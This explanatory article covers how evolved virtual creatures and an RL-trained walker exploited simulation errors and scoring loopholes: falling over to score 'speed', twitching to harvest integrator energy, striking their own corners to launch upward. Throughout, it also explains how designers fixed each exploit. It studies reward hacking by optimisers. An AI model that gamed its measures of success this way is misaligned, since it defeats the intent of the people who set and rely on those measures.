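# Physics exploits and scoring loopholes in evolved virtual creatures

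## How virtual creatures are evolved and simulated

A virtual creature is a simulated body and the simulated controller that moves it. An evolutionary algorithm, a computer version of selective breeding, usually produces both. The algorithm builds a population of creatures from coded descriptions, tests each one in a simulated world, and copies the descriptions of the best performers, with random changes, to make the next population. After dozens of rounds, the creatures can swim or crawl, sometimes in ways an animator would be unlikely to think of.

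Karl Sims built the best-known system of this kind at Thinking Machines Corporation. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, shows creatures made of blocks swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and competing for a green cube. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) contrasts the system with worlds such as Tierra, in which computer programs copied themselves and no explicit formula decided which could reproduce. Sims's system used such a formula, called a fitness function, to score every creature. Taylor credits the creatures' lifelike movement as much to the accuracy of the simulated physics as to their controllers. Because their movement depends on the simulated physics, the creatures also adapt to any errors in it.

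### Bodies and controllers

Sims's creatures consist of rectangular blocks joined together. The genotype, the coded description from which a creature grows, is a directed graph, which is a set of nodes with one-way connections between them. Each node specifies a block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block (one of seven, from rigid to freely swivelling) and how far the joint can bend. Each connection specifies the new block's position on the parent's surface, its orientation, its scale and whether it is a mirror image.

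To grow a body, the program starts at a root node and follows the connections, adding a block at each node it reaches. Connections can loop, so a node that connects to itself produces a chain of similar blocks, like the segments of a worm. A number stored in the node sets the length of the chain. Two connections from a trunk node to the same leg node produce two legs. A short genotype can therefore describe a creature with many limbs, and one mutation in the leg node alters every leg.

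The controller is part of the same graph. Each node holds a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and effectors, and the program copies this circuitry along with the block, so each leg has its own. Sensors measure joint angles, contact with a surface or the direction of a light. Each neuron computes one of 23 functions, including sums, thresholds, memory and two kinds of oscillator. Effectors turn the resulting signals into forces at the joints. Sims capped the force at each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks the joint connects. Because mass grows with volume, a large creature is weaker for its weight, as a large animal is.

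### Scoring and breeding

Before testing, Sims discarded creatures with too many parts and creatures whose overlapping parts did not separate in a short trial simulation. The rest spent about 10 simulated seconds in a test world.

For swimming, Karl Sims switched gravity off, added drag and scored the speed of the creature's centre of mass. He measured distance from the starting point, so circling scored poorly, and gave extra weight to the last phase of the test, so steady paddling scored better than a single initial shove. For walking, he restored gravity, added a ground with friction and ignored vertical speed. The jumping score was the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part, and the light-following score was the average speed towards the light over several trials.

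A separate version of the system pitted two creatures against each other for 8 seconds. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from a cube, the first creature scores

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂),

which runs from 0 to 2 and gives 1 for a tie. A creature can raise this score by reaching the cube or by keeping its opponent away from it.

The population was typically 300. The 60 highest-scoring creatures survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. Survivors with higher scores had more offspring. Sims made 40 per cent of the offspring by mutating a copy of a single parent. Another 30 per cent came from crossover, which takes some nodes from one parent and the rest from another. The remaining 30 per cent came from grafting, which attaches part of one parent's graph to the other's. A mutation could resize a block, add a node or redirect a connection, and small changes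 were more likely than large ones.

Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor CM-5, his employer's parallel computer. It created roughly 24,000 creatures, too many for anyone to watch, and Sims inspected the most successful ones at the end.

### One time step of a physics engine

All of this testing happens inside a physics engine, the software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. The engine approximates continuous motion in time steps, short jumps of perhaps a hundredth of a second, and repeats the same work at each one. *Animation*, a set of university lecture slides on game programming by Sheffer and van de Panne, lists that work as forces, integration (updating velocities and positions), collision detection and collision resolution. The order varies between engines. *Interactive Simulation of Rigid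 Body Dynamics in Computer Graphics* (Bender, Erleben and Trinkle, 2014) describes a loop that starts with collision detection and moves the bodies last. The physics system in Unity, a game engine, also computes new velocities from contacts and joints before it moves the bodies.

**Forces.** The engine adds up everything that pushes or turns each body, such as gravity, muscle forces and drag, and divides by mass to get an acceleration. The force formulas can introduce error. Sims's simulated water, for example, resisted each exposed surface in proportion to the surface's area and its speed perpendicular to itself, without modeling any moving fluid. Creatures evolved in this water are good at swimming under that formula, which only roughly matches real water.

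**Integration.** The integrator is the rule that turns accelerations into new velocities and positions. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, assumes that nothing changes during the step. For a body of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with a step of length h, it computes

new position = x + h·v
new velocity = v − h·(k/m)·x

from the old position x and the old velocity v. Sheffer and van de Panne show the result spiralling outwards, even with small steps, when it should go round in a closed loop. The size of the error follows from the two equations. Inserting the new values into the formula for total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², makes the cross terms cancel and leaves the old energy multiplied by 1 + h²k/m. The factor always exceeds 1, so the body gains energy at every step with no source to supply it. A spring that should bounce once a second, simulated in steps of a hundredth of a second, gains about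 48 per cent in its first second. Steps of a thousandth cut the gain to about 4 per cent. Because k/m is larger for stiff springs and light bodies, fast vibration of small parts gains the most.

Some integrators work better than explicit Euler. The midpoint method takes half a step, calculates the forces there and uses them for the whole step. Implicit Euler uses the forces at the end of the step, which it must first solve for. On the same spring, it loses energy, whereas explicit Euler gains it. Sims's published system used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which samples the forces several times within a step, estimates the error and shortens the step when the error is large. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second.

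**Collision detection.** The engine now checks for bodies that touch or overlap. Checking every pair in detail would be slow, so it first compares simple enclosing shapes, such as spheres or boxes, and examines closely only the pairs whose enclosures meet. Because the engine checks only between steps, it can detect a collision late or miss it. A limb moving at 10 metres per second travels 33 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, so it can be deep inside the ground, or through a thin obstacle, before the next check. Sims's code went back and shortened the step until new overlaps fell below a tolerance. It also let connected blocks overlap near their joint by testing a clipped version of the smaller block.

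**Collision response.** The engine must then stop the bodies from passing through each other. One way is to apply an impulse, which changes velocity instantly. The engine reverses the part of the velocity that points into the surface and reduces it to model an imperfect bounce.

Penalty contact instead places an invisible spring between the overlapping bodies. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) gives a typical formula for the force,

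f = k(1 + b·δ̇)₊ · δ₊,

where δ is the depth of overlap, δ̇ is the rate at which it grows, k is the stiffness of the spring, b sets the damping, and the plus signs replace negative values by zero. The deeper the overlap, the harder the push. The weak point is the handover from detection. A spring compressed to depth δ holds energy ½kδ², and in a real collision the moving body pays for it by slowing down on the way in. If a long time step drops the body at that depth without its having met the spring at all, the engine still pushes it out with the full force, and the creature receives energy that it never spent. Sims combined the two methods, with impulses for fast impacts and penalty springs for slow contact.

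A constraint solver treats each joint and each contact as a condition on the bodies and computes the forces that keep the conditions true, instead of pushing bodies apart after they overlap. Bender and colleagues use the example of two spheres, where the gap between the surfaces is the distance between the centres minus the sum of the radii. If the solver holds the gap at exactly zero, the spheres stay touching, and the force may push or pull. If it only forbids a negative gap, the spheres can separate but never overlap, and the force can only push.

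When many blocks are in contact, each force affects the others, so the solver has to find all the forces together. Bullet, a widely used physics engine, corrects one contact at a time while holding the rest fixed, then repeats the process. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* notes that Bullet may stop after a set number of rounds, before it has converged on a solution. Joints can then drift apart and bodies can sink into each other.

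Even when a solver finishes, it may have solved an altered problem. Exact laws of contact and friction are difficult to handle mathematically, and *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that relaxed versions always have a unique solution, "at the price of physical artifacts". *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, describes one such artifact in which contact forces act on a sliding body before it touches the surface, at a distance equal to the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed.

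Greater accuracy at any of these stages takes more computing time, a trade-off that Bender and colleagues describe as inherent in interactive simulation. The trade-off matters more in evolution, because one run needs thousands of simulations, and these take up most of its computing time. A designer who doubles the time step can test about twice as many creatures in the same time.

### Physics exploits and measurement loopholes

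A physics exploit is behaviour that scores well because the simulation departs from the physics it should follow. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes one from Sims's early swimming runs, in which creatures gained energy from integration errors by twitching small body parts very fast. A measurement loophole is physically possible behaviour that scores well on the fitness function but isn't what the designer wanted to reward. For example, when Sims first scored creatures for speed over the ground, they grew tall and fell over.

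Fixing a physics exploit means changing the engine, while fixing a scoring loophole means changing the score or the test. Only the loophole still works outside the simulator. A tall body that topples in simulation will also topple on a laboratory floor, but a physical robot cannot draw energy from an integration error. Losing that energy contributes to the reality gap, the difference between how an evolved design performs in simulation and on a physical robot. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison of the methods in common robot simulators, found that some standard approximations can widen the gap severely.

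Lehman and colleagues make a similar distinction between "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", but they draw it slightly differently. In one of their examples, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms ended with all the atoms at a single point in space. They classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but under the definitions used here it is a physics exploit, because the physicists' energy model allowed something physically impossible.

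Selection finds both physics exploits and scoring loopholes because it compares scores, not how well creatures match the designer's intention. Suppose a mutation makes a creature twitch slightly, and an integration error turns the twitch into a little extra speed. The fitness function records the speed but not its origin, so the creature ranks higher and leaves more offspring. Some of them twitch faster, and within a few generations twitching can become the population's way of moving. A small improvement in ordinary paddling would spread the same way. Which of the two wins depends on which adds more to the score with fewer mutations, and Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the behaviour the experimenter intended.

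### The collection by Lehman and colleagues

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is the main source for several of the best-known cases. It appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and built the article from 32 anecdotes, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The co-authors include Sims, Peter Krčah (who evolved jumping robots) and Nick Cheney (who evolved soft robots), so the accounts of their cases are first-hand.

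Little of this material had been published before. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. They describe their collection as fact-checked, but much of it still relies on memory, and Sims was recalling work from 24 years earlier. His account has some support from film, since his page for the 1994 video mentions "Virtual Creature Bloopers", a set of outtakes of creatures that had found unexpected ways to cheat.

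The collection shows that exploits have happened to competent people in many laboratories, but not how often they happen. The organisers asked for surprises and kept what they call a "greatest hits" selection. They did not ask for reports of runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, which may well be right, but calculating a rate would require a count of all the runs. They suggest surveying practitioners next, and caution that a survey would also depend on self-reports.

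## Sims's walking creatures: growing tall and falling over

When Karl Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs that pushed or bodies that slithered. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the creatures instead became tall and rigid. They toppled when the trial began, which gave them high speed without any walking. Some then somersaulted, which kept them moving forward longer.

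In 1994 Sims wrote only that it can be necessary to stop land creatures from reaching high speeds by simply falling over, and then described the remedy. The details about height, rigidity and somersaults come from the 2020 account and its accompanying film. Neither text gives the creatures' dimensions, their scores or the number of runs that ended this way, so any estimate of the size of the advantage has to come from mechanics.

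### Why toppling scored well

Take a uniform pole of height H standing on its end. This is an illustration, and the numbers are not measurements of Sims's creatures. The pole's centre of mass is halfway up, directly above the base. If the pole topples about its base and ends flat on the ground, the centre of mass has moved sideways by H/2. Averaged over ten seconds, that gives

score = (H/2)/10 = H/20.

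A 1-metre pole scores 0.05 metres per second and a 4-metre pole scores 0.2.

A 1-metre pole that starts with a one-degree lean takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the ground, and a 4-metre pole with the same lean takes about 2.7 seconds. Both then lie still for the rest of the trial. The fall time grows with the square root of the pole's height, but the distance grows in direct proportion to the height. Extra height therefore keeps raising the score, at least until the pole is more than 50 metres tall and can no longer finish falling in ten seconds.

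If a pole lying flat then somersaulted, swinging over its far end and landing flat again, its centre of mass would advance by a further H, and the 4-metre pole's score would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A plain pole loses too much energy on impact to do this, but a body with a suitable shape or a little muscle might manage part of it.

These speeds are low for a walker, but the first generation contained no walkers. Sims started from random genotypes, and a random body with a random controller seldom travels far. A body only has to be long in one dimension to topple, but to walk it needs limbs of suitable lengths, joints that bend in useful directions and a controller that moves them in rhythm.

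The genotype also made tall bodies easy to evolve. One of the seven joint types was rigid, and a single mutation to the number that set a chain's length could turn a short stack of blocks into a tall one. Sims scaled most mutations to the value they altered, so a long block could change by more than a short one. If height rose by 10 per cent a generation, a 1-metre creature would pass 4 metres in 15 generations, and his runs lasted 50 to 100 generations. Each survivor's number of offspring was proportional to its score, so the 4-metre pole would have four times as many offspring as the 1-metre pole.

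Two other features of the system probably helped topplers. The cap on muscle force made large walkers weak for their weight, but didn't affect topplers, which need no muscle. Sims also cut short the trials of creatures whose scores so far made them unlikely to survive. If that rule already applied in the early runs, it favoured topplers. A 4-metre pole has averaged about 0.7 metres per second by the time it hits the ground, whereas a creature that starts slowly has barely moved by then.

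The swimming score gave extra weight to the end of the trial. On land, the same weighting would have greatly lowered the score of a creature that moved by falling over, because it does all its travelling in the first three seconds. No description of the early walking runs mentions such a weighting.

### Settling before scoring

Sims kept the walking score the same but changed the start of the test. Before scoring began, he ran the simulation with no friction or muscle force until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum.

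A jointed body cannot hold itself up with its muscles off, and without friction, a body propped on splayed legs slides down until it rests on something stable. Removing friction also prevents a falling body from gaining distance, because a frictionless floor can push only straight up and the body's centre of mass drops vertically. As the pole falls, its foot slides back and its centre of mass does not move forward.

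This works for any body that cannot stand unaided, but not for one that can, because a stable pose need not be the lowest one. A block 4 metres tall and 1 metre wide, standing on its end, is already stable, so the settling phase leaves it upright with its centre of mass 2 metres above the ground. Tipping the block over its edge raises its centre of mass by about 6 centimetres, after which the centre of mass drops by more than 1.5 metres. The fall would release about 25 times the energy a muscle needed to start it, and would leave the centre of mass 2.5 metres to one side, for a score of 0.25 metres per second.

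So a tower with a small limb for tipping itself over could still have evolved, but Sims does not report one. His walkers shuffled, hobbled and crawled like inchworms, and some rocked themselves along by wagging an appendage in the air. Sims notes on his page for the film that its creatures came from many independent simulations. He chose which ones to show, so a creature that tipped itself over could have appeared in a run he left out.

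Still, there are two reasons to expect that the repair worked well in practice. First, height alone no longer raised the score, so evolution had to find a tall, stable body and a muscle to tip it over at the same time. Second, a single fall earns a fixed distance, while evolution can keep improving a gait, and any creature that shuffled along at 0.3 metres per second would have beaten the 4-metre tower.

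### The contest for a cube

Falling is even more useful in the contest version of the system, where two creatures compete for a cube and the score compares their final distances from it. Sims scored walking by the creature's overall speed, but in the contest he measured from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on the creature's surface. A pole of height H that topples toward the cube is therefore measured from its tip, which moves a horizontal distance H, twice as far as its centre of mass.

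Suppose that two creatures stand 2 metres from the centre of a half-metre cube. One is a 2-metre pole that falls across the cube, which leaves its surface 0.25 metres from the centre. The other never moves. The pole's score is then

f₁ = 1 + (2 − 0.25)/(2 + 0.25) ≈ 1.78,

out of a maximum of 2, and its opponent gets 0.22. The pole might even earn a bonus. Sims reduced the distance further for a creature that touched the cube on the side away from its own centre of mass, so that when both creatures reached the cube, the one that surrounded it more would win. A long body lying across the cube could qualify without doing anything else.

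Sims took two precautions. He let each creature's body settle under gravity until it was stable, much as he did for walking. He then started it under a slanted plane, which met the ground on the creature's side of the cube and rose away from the cube. The creature had to touch both the ground and the plane, so a taller creature started further from the cube.

The effect depends on the plane's slope. If the plane meets the ground at distance s from the cube and rises at 45 degrees, a thin pole of height H has to stand at distance s + H. When it falls towards the cube, its tip lands at distance s whatever its height, so growing taller gains nothing. A taller pole's tip would land closer to the cube under a steeper plane and farther away under a shallower one. Sims described the plane only as diagonal.

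It is less clear whether tall creatures had been winning the contest by falling. The literary critic Katherine Hayles writes that some evolved to exceptional heights and fell on the cube before their opponents could reach it, and that Sims responded with a formula that took height into account. Sims says only that the starting zones help prevent the "inelegant strategy" of falling onto the cube, without saying that he had seen it, and he describes a slanted plane rather than a formula. Hayles's version is plausible given his experience with the walking creatures.

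Some contest creatures still fell forward despite the precautions. Sims reports that they reached out as they fell and landed on top of the cube. He lists this with crawling, rolling and walking as a way to reach the cube, and does not call it a failure of the rules.

Opponents may have limited the falling strategy more than the starting zones did. Sims collected the best creatures from many runs and played them against each other. The most successful strategy was to bat the cube aside with one arm and catch it with the other, and the overall winner did this very quickly. Most of the creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did, so one that simply fell towards the cube's starting position would miss if a rival had already moved the cube.

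### When a fall counts as locomotion

Sims used "walking" loosely, for any form of movement over land, so falling was not in itself against the rules. His word "inelegant" is a judgement of taste. A firmer test is where the energy comes from and whether the movement can continue. A creature that topples gets its energy from its starting height, which it can use only once. Lengthening the trial therefore lowers its average speed. The 4-metre pole averages 0.2 metres per second over 10 seconds but only 0.02 over 100, while a steady gait averages the same speed however long the trial lasts.

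By this test, a lot of falling counts as real locomotion. People fall forward a little at each step and catch themselves. One of Sims's contest creatures rolled by tumbling with two arm-like appendages, and its muscles had to lift it again in every cycle. In *Co-evolving morphology and control of soft robots using a single genome* (2022), one of the best soft robots crossed flat ground at high speed by doing front-flips, and most of the others in that task made big jumps. Neither movement looks much like walking, but a robot can continue either one as long as there is ground ahead.

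The test works less well for the cube contest. A creature may need to reach the cube only once, so it hardly matters that it cannot repeat a fall. That leaves only the source of the energy to judge by. A creature that lunges at the cube with its muscles has done what Sims wanted, while one that is merely tall gets there on energy from its starting pose. The creatures that reached out as they fell were probably doing some of each.

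### Ha's two-legged walker

The toppling walker reappeared 24 years later in a different kind of search. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) trained a simulated two-legged walker's controller together with eight numbers that set the lengths and widths of its four leg segments. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller to collect more reward, and Ha's version resembled evolution. In each round his program drew 192 variants from a probability distribution, tested each one 16 times and shifted the distribution towards the variants that did well. The walker had to cross randomly generated terrain within a time limit without falling over.

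Ha allowed each dimension of the walker's body to change by at most 75 per cent of its original value. The walker learned to hop on springy legs and averaged 359 points, against 347 for a walker with the original body. Over ten runs of each kind, walkers with learned bodies averaged between 352 and 359 points, and those with the original body between 343 and 347. An average above 300 counts as solving the task.

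The learned dimensions suggest that the search would have produced more extreme legs if the size limits had allowed it. In the run that scored 359, all four leg widths ended at the smallest size Ha permitted. On a harder course with obstacles and pits, two leg segments grew from 34 units to about 59, just under the limit of 59.5.

In the paper, Ha warns that removing the limit may produce unrealistic designs, and he refers readers to a collection of bloopers for examples. When he lifted the limit, the search usually lengthened the rear legs early in training, and the walker tumbled further along the course. He then switched to a scaling rule that made very large bodies easier to reach. The search produced an extremely tall walker that covered the whole course by falling over and landing at the exit, although the task was to get there without falling.

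Ha already knew that designs can exploit their simulations, since he cites the collection of such cases by Lehman and colleagues. To prevent this, Sims removed the energy in the body's starting pose but let it take almost any shape, whereas Ha restricted the body itself. Ha's limit is simple to apply, and the walkers in his ten runs kept scoring well under it, but it requires a reasonable body to start from. He acknowledges that his method can only adjust an existing design and cannot discover truly new bodies as Sims's did. He adds that this may suit a game designer who wants a better two-legged character, not a faster one with some other shape.

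Another of Ha's experiments suggests a milder remedy. To save material, he multiplied the reward by 1 + log(original leg area/new leg area). The legs shrank to 8 per cent of their original area, and the walker still averaged 323 points on the easier course, before the multiplier. The rule would also reduce the reward for a giant body, though Ha did not introduce it to prevent toppling. If the logarithm is the natural one, a walker with twice the original leg area keeps about 31 per cent of its reward.

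### Fixed bodies and height cutoffs

A creature can raise its score by falling even if it has not grown tall. In *Walk the Robot*, Meek, Tallent and colleagues (2025) designed a two-legged soft robot by hand and evolved only its controller. They used EvoGym, a two-dimensional simulator with robots made of soft and rigid squares. The score was the change in the average horizontal position of all the points in the robot's body. The formula did not require the robot to stay upright, so a forward fall would count as progress.

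A fall would also be easier to find than a gait. The robot had eight squares that could expand or contract, each with its own small neural network, and 72 numbers described all eight networks. Each generation had only 12 candidates. The robot can fall just by losing its balance, while running requires the eight squares to work in time with one another. A square that receives new commands too quickly also never finishes expanding or contracting. With a fixed body, a fall covers only a small distance, but that is still more than standing still would. Even so, two-legged robots of this kind consistently developed a running gait in the team's preliminary tests, which used EvoGym's built-in evolution methods.

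Many current experiments handle falls by ending the trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, measured how much this rule affects the choice of body. They took 100 bodies from an earlier evolutionary study and trained new controllers for each one to walk forward on flat ground. One version of the training ended a trial when the torso fell below 20 per cent of its starting height, a second used 50 per cent, and a third had no cutoff. They ran each version three times per body, which produced 900 controllers, and scored them all the same way.

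The rule changed which bodies ranked highest. The rankings after training with the 50 per cent cutoff and with no cutoff had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order. Random variation between training runs alone would have left the correlation at about 0.89. Training with no cutoff, rather than the 20 per cent cutoff, reduced reward per step by 45 per cent for bodies that had evolved on flat ground and by 16 per cent for bodies that had evolved on rough terrain. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the flat-ground bodies had rarely had to deal with the positions that follow a fall.

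They report no creature that won by toppling, but a height cutoff would do little to stop one. If the torso is at the top of the 4-metre pole, the pole has tilted by 60 degrees by the time the torso sinks to half its starting height, and the pole's centre of mass has already covered 87 per cent of its sideways journey. With a 20 per cent cutoff, the figure is 98 per cent. The toppler keeps nearly all of its gain and loses only the time it would have spent lying still. The cutoff harms a robot that could have got up again or crawled far more. In these experiments, the length of the trial discourages toppling instead, since a robot that stays on its feet can go on collecting reward for 20 seconds.

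The cutoff also works poorly with the starting pose. Each trial begins with the lowest point of the body 15 to 25 centimetres above the floor, so the robot drops before it can walk, whereas Sims's walkers had finished dropping before their trials began. If the controller does nothing, 45 of the 100 bodies are below the 50 per cent cutoff after one second. For the 28 shortest bodies, the 20 per cent cutoff is lower than a torso lying on the floor, so the rule never takes effect.

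Scoring by average reward per step has a related problem, because the average covers only the time before the trial ends. The 4-metre pole would therefore score about 0.7 metres per second instead of 0.2. Qiu and colleagues checked for this distortion by counting every step after an early end as zero, and the difference between the flat-ground and rough-terrain bodies remained.

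## Sims's swimmers and jumpers: energy from simulation errors

A toppling tower obeys the laws of motion and uses energy it had at the start, but two other groups of creatures in Karl Sims's early runs gained energy from simulation errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes swimmers that exploited errors in the integrator by twitching small body parts very quickly, which moved them through the water at unrealistic speeds. It also describes jumpers that exploited a bug in the code for detecting and resolving collisions by knocking two of their own corners together, which sent them into the air.

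### Twitching swimmers

Sims's simulator at first used explicit Euler integration, which treats rates of change as constant during each time step. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up when parts moved faster. A small block on a spring illustrates why. The calculation is not Sims's own, and it assumes a time step of a thirtieth of a second.

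Let the block swing without friction at angular frequency ω, which is 2π times the number of swings per second. Explicit Euler multiplies its energy at each step of length h by 1 + h²k/m, where k is the spring's stiffness and m the block's mass. Because k/m equals ω², that factor is also

1 + (ωh)².

One second contains 30 steps, and the gains compound.

| Swings per second | Energy multiplied at each step by | Energy multiplied in one second by |
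|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.011 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.044 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 130 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 22,000 |

A designer who tested this simulator with slow paddling would see a modest surplus, which the drag of the water would probably hide.

Drag also explains why only fast parts gain energy. If drag removes the block's energy at a rate d per second, explicit Euler multiplies the energy at each step by an average of 1 − dh + (ωh)², so the block gains energy whenever ω²h is greater than d. If drag should leave the block with 5 per cent of its energy after one second, d is about 3, and the break-even point is about 1.5 swings per second. A slower block still comes to rest, though later than it should, while a faster one swings increasingly hard until something else stops it, such as the range of its joint.

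A part well below the break-even point can also cross it just by shrinking. Halving every dimension of the block cuts its mass to an eighth and its surface area to a quarter. On the same spring, ω² becomes eight times as large, but drag per unit of mass only doubles.

Sims's creatures contained springs of this kind, at least in the published version of the system. When a joint bent beyond its limit, a spring force pushed it back, so a light flap driven against its stop would behave much like the block in the example. Even a tiny flap could have a strong muscle if it was attached to a thick trunk, because Sims set a joint's maximum force by the larger cross-section of the two blocks it connected.

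Sims gave extra weight to the last phase of the swimming test to guard against swimmers that relied on one initial shove. If this weighting was already in place in the early runs, it may have added to the twitchers' advantage, because their surplus energy compounds and their speed could be highest in that phase.

### Self-striking jumpers

Sims scored jumpers by the greatest height their lowest part reached. A jumper therefore needs only one burst of free energy, while a swimmer needs a steady supply to keep up its speed. If a collision goes wrong once in ten seconds and throws the creature 5 metres up, it scores 5 metres, even if it does nothing else in the trial.

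Lehman and colleagues write that the error occurred when corners of two body parts touched "in a certain way", and that the creatures then popped up like impossibly strong grasshoppers. The paper does not identify the faulty code, but corners are a likely place for a fault. The direction in which to separate two blocks is obvious when they meet face to face, but when they meet at their corners, a shift of a millimetre can change which face the program pushes against, and therefore the direction of the push and the calculated depth of overlap.

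A late collision check would also be enough to launch a creature, if the simulator used penalty contact, which pushes overlapping bodies apart with a spring. Suppose the spring is so stiff that a creature resting its whole weight on it sinks by a distance s. Its stiffness is then mg/s, where m is the creature's mass and g the acceleration of gravity. If the program first notices a collision at overlap δ, the spring starts out with an energy of ½(mg/s)δ² that the creature never supplied. Should all of it go into lifting the creature, the height gained is

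H = δ²/(2s).

With s at 1 millimetre, an overlap of 5 centimetres gives 1.25 metres, and one of 10 centimetres gives 5 metres. A corner moving at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, covers 5 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. These numbers are again illustrative, and they are an upper limit because some of the energy would go into spinning the creature or shaking its limbs.

A spring between two parts of the same body pushes them equally in opposite directions, so it cannot raise the body's centre of mass by itself. The lower part has to press on the ground, which pushes back and lifts the creature, as it does a real grasshopper. If the bug also made the two pushes unequal, the creature could take off without touching the ground. Either fault fits the 2020 description.

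The collision itself evolved easily. Sims's published collision code ignored overlap near a joint but still detected a limb's far end hitting the block the limb was attached to. Each face of each block had a contact sensor that responded to the creature's own body as well as to the ground. Once a chance blow had improved a creature's score, a mutation could connect the sensor to the muscles and make the limb strike again.

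Sims mentions another jumping score, the average height of the lowest part over the whole trial, which would have reduced the value of a single glitch. A creature thrown 5 metres up is airborne for about two seconds, so its average height over a ten-second trial is only about 0.7 metres. But a creature that struck itself again on each landing would average more than 3 metres. The other score would therefore have penalised rare accidents but left a reliable exploit in place, because only repairing the collision code removes the source of the energy.

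### Sims's warning and the paddle story

Both of these stories were published late. Sims warned in his two technical papers of 1994 that any bug that leaks energy, "or even round-off errors, will inevitably be discovered and exploited" by evolving creatures. He added that this can be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical. The remark suggests he had seen this happen, but neither paper mentions twitching swimmers or colliding corners.

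Those details come from the 2020 collection, which Sims co-authored. The 1994 papers support the swimming story indirectly. By then the simulator used an elaborate integrator that adjusted its own step size, which is the change a programmer would make after trouble with explicit Euler. The papers support the jumping story less. The published collision code has several precautions, but a careful programmer might have included them without seeing a creature launch itself.

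A different story circulated long before 2020. In *The Power of Simulation*, Hayles writes that some creatures grew appendages like paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them. In her account, they exploited a bug in how the simulated physics defined conservation of momentum, the rule that a body cannot change its overall motion without something outside it to push against. Her next sentence quotes Sims's warning and cites a page of one of the 1994 papers for it, but the paddle story does not appear in that paper.

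Hayles worked from those two papers and from the videotape of the creatures, which she saw thanks to Nicholas Gessler, who got it from Sims. She also credits Gessler with many of the essay's ideas, after several years of discussion, so she may have heard about the paddles in conversation. She repeats the story almost word for word in *My Mother Was a Computer*. The book's notes give sources for the quotations before and after the story, but not for the sentence about the paddles.

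Her version resembles both of the later ones. The creatures use fast-moving appendages to travel steadily, like the twitching swimmers, and they strike their own bodies, like the jumpers. She may have heard of a third exploit or merged two. Her account of the cube contest is also loose. She first describes a rule that made taller creatures start further back, then a paragraph later treats it as a limit on how tall the creatures can get.

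A creature can travel by hitting itself if the floor has friction. It swings a paddle in one direction, too gently to make its body slide, and then stops the paddle with a blow that jerks the body along. Some of Sims's legitimate walkers did something similar when they wagged an appendage in the air to rock themselves forward. With a momentum bug, a creature wouldn't need the floor. When a paddle hits the trunk, the engine should give the trunk an impulse and the paddle an equal and opposite one. If the engine left out the paddle's impulse, a blow that delivers 2 kilogram-metres per second to the trunk of a 10-kilogram creature would add 0.2 metres per second to the speed of the whole body, and five blows a second would add 1 metre per second every second.

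Even with correct collision code, the integrator could have produced a weaker version of the same fault. Sims's published simulator described a body by its joint angles, and the momentum of a swinging limb depends on both its angle and its speed. Explicit Euler computes the new angle and speed from the old ones, so each step slightly changes the body's total momentum, and the change grows with the speed of the swing. This is speculative, but if the early simulator also worked with joint angles, "free energy" in the 2020 account and "momentum" in Hayles's could describe the same integration error. The 2020 account is the better authority on what the creatures did, because Sims helped to write it.

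### How the published simulator limited free energy

Lehman and colleagues say only that the exploits were patched. The 1994 papers describe the repaired simulator but not the history of the repairs, so linking a particular feature to a particular exploit is an inference, except for the replacement of explicit Euler.

The new integrator was the fourth-order Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method. The true motion over a step can be written as a series in powers of the step length h. Explicit Euler matches this series only up to the h term, so its error in each step starts at h². A fourth-order method matches it up to h⁴, so its error starts at h⁵. Halving the step roughly halves the error that explicit Euler accumulates over a second, and reduces that of a fourth-order method by a factor of about 16.

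Higher-order formulas still leave some error. On the spring that swings three times a second, with the same step of a thirtieth of a second, Fehlberg's fourth-order formula gains about 0.9 per cent in energy over one second, while explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 22,000. The classic fourth-order Runge-Kutta formula loses about 2.4 per cent. A loss is safer than a gain in an evolutionary run because it gives a creature no extra energy to exploit, but whether energy is lost or gained depends on the details of the formula and on the frequency.

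Even with a better formula, a fixed step would still have let creatures gain energy by twitching faster. If the block swings 20 times a second, each step covers two-thirds of a swing, and Fehlberg's formula multiplies the energy more than fortyfold at every step. Evolution could have produced swings that fast with a smaller flap or a stiffer joint. Sims closed this loophole by having the simulator shorten the step when the estimated error was too large, so faster twitching led to smaller steps.

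Smaller steps probably discouraged twitching further because they take more computing time. To keep his processors busy, Sims began each new generation before the slowest tests had finished and passed over the creatures still being simulated. In the contest version, he gave such creatures a score of zero. A violent twitcher therefore risked losing its chance to reproduce because it took too long to simulate. Sims presents the rule as a way to save time and doesn't connect it with exploits.

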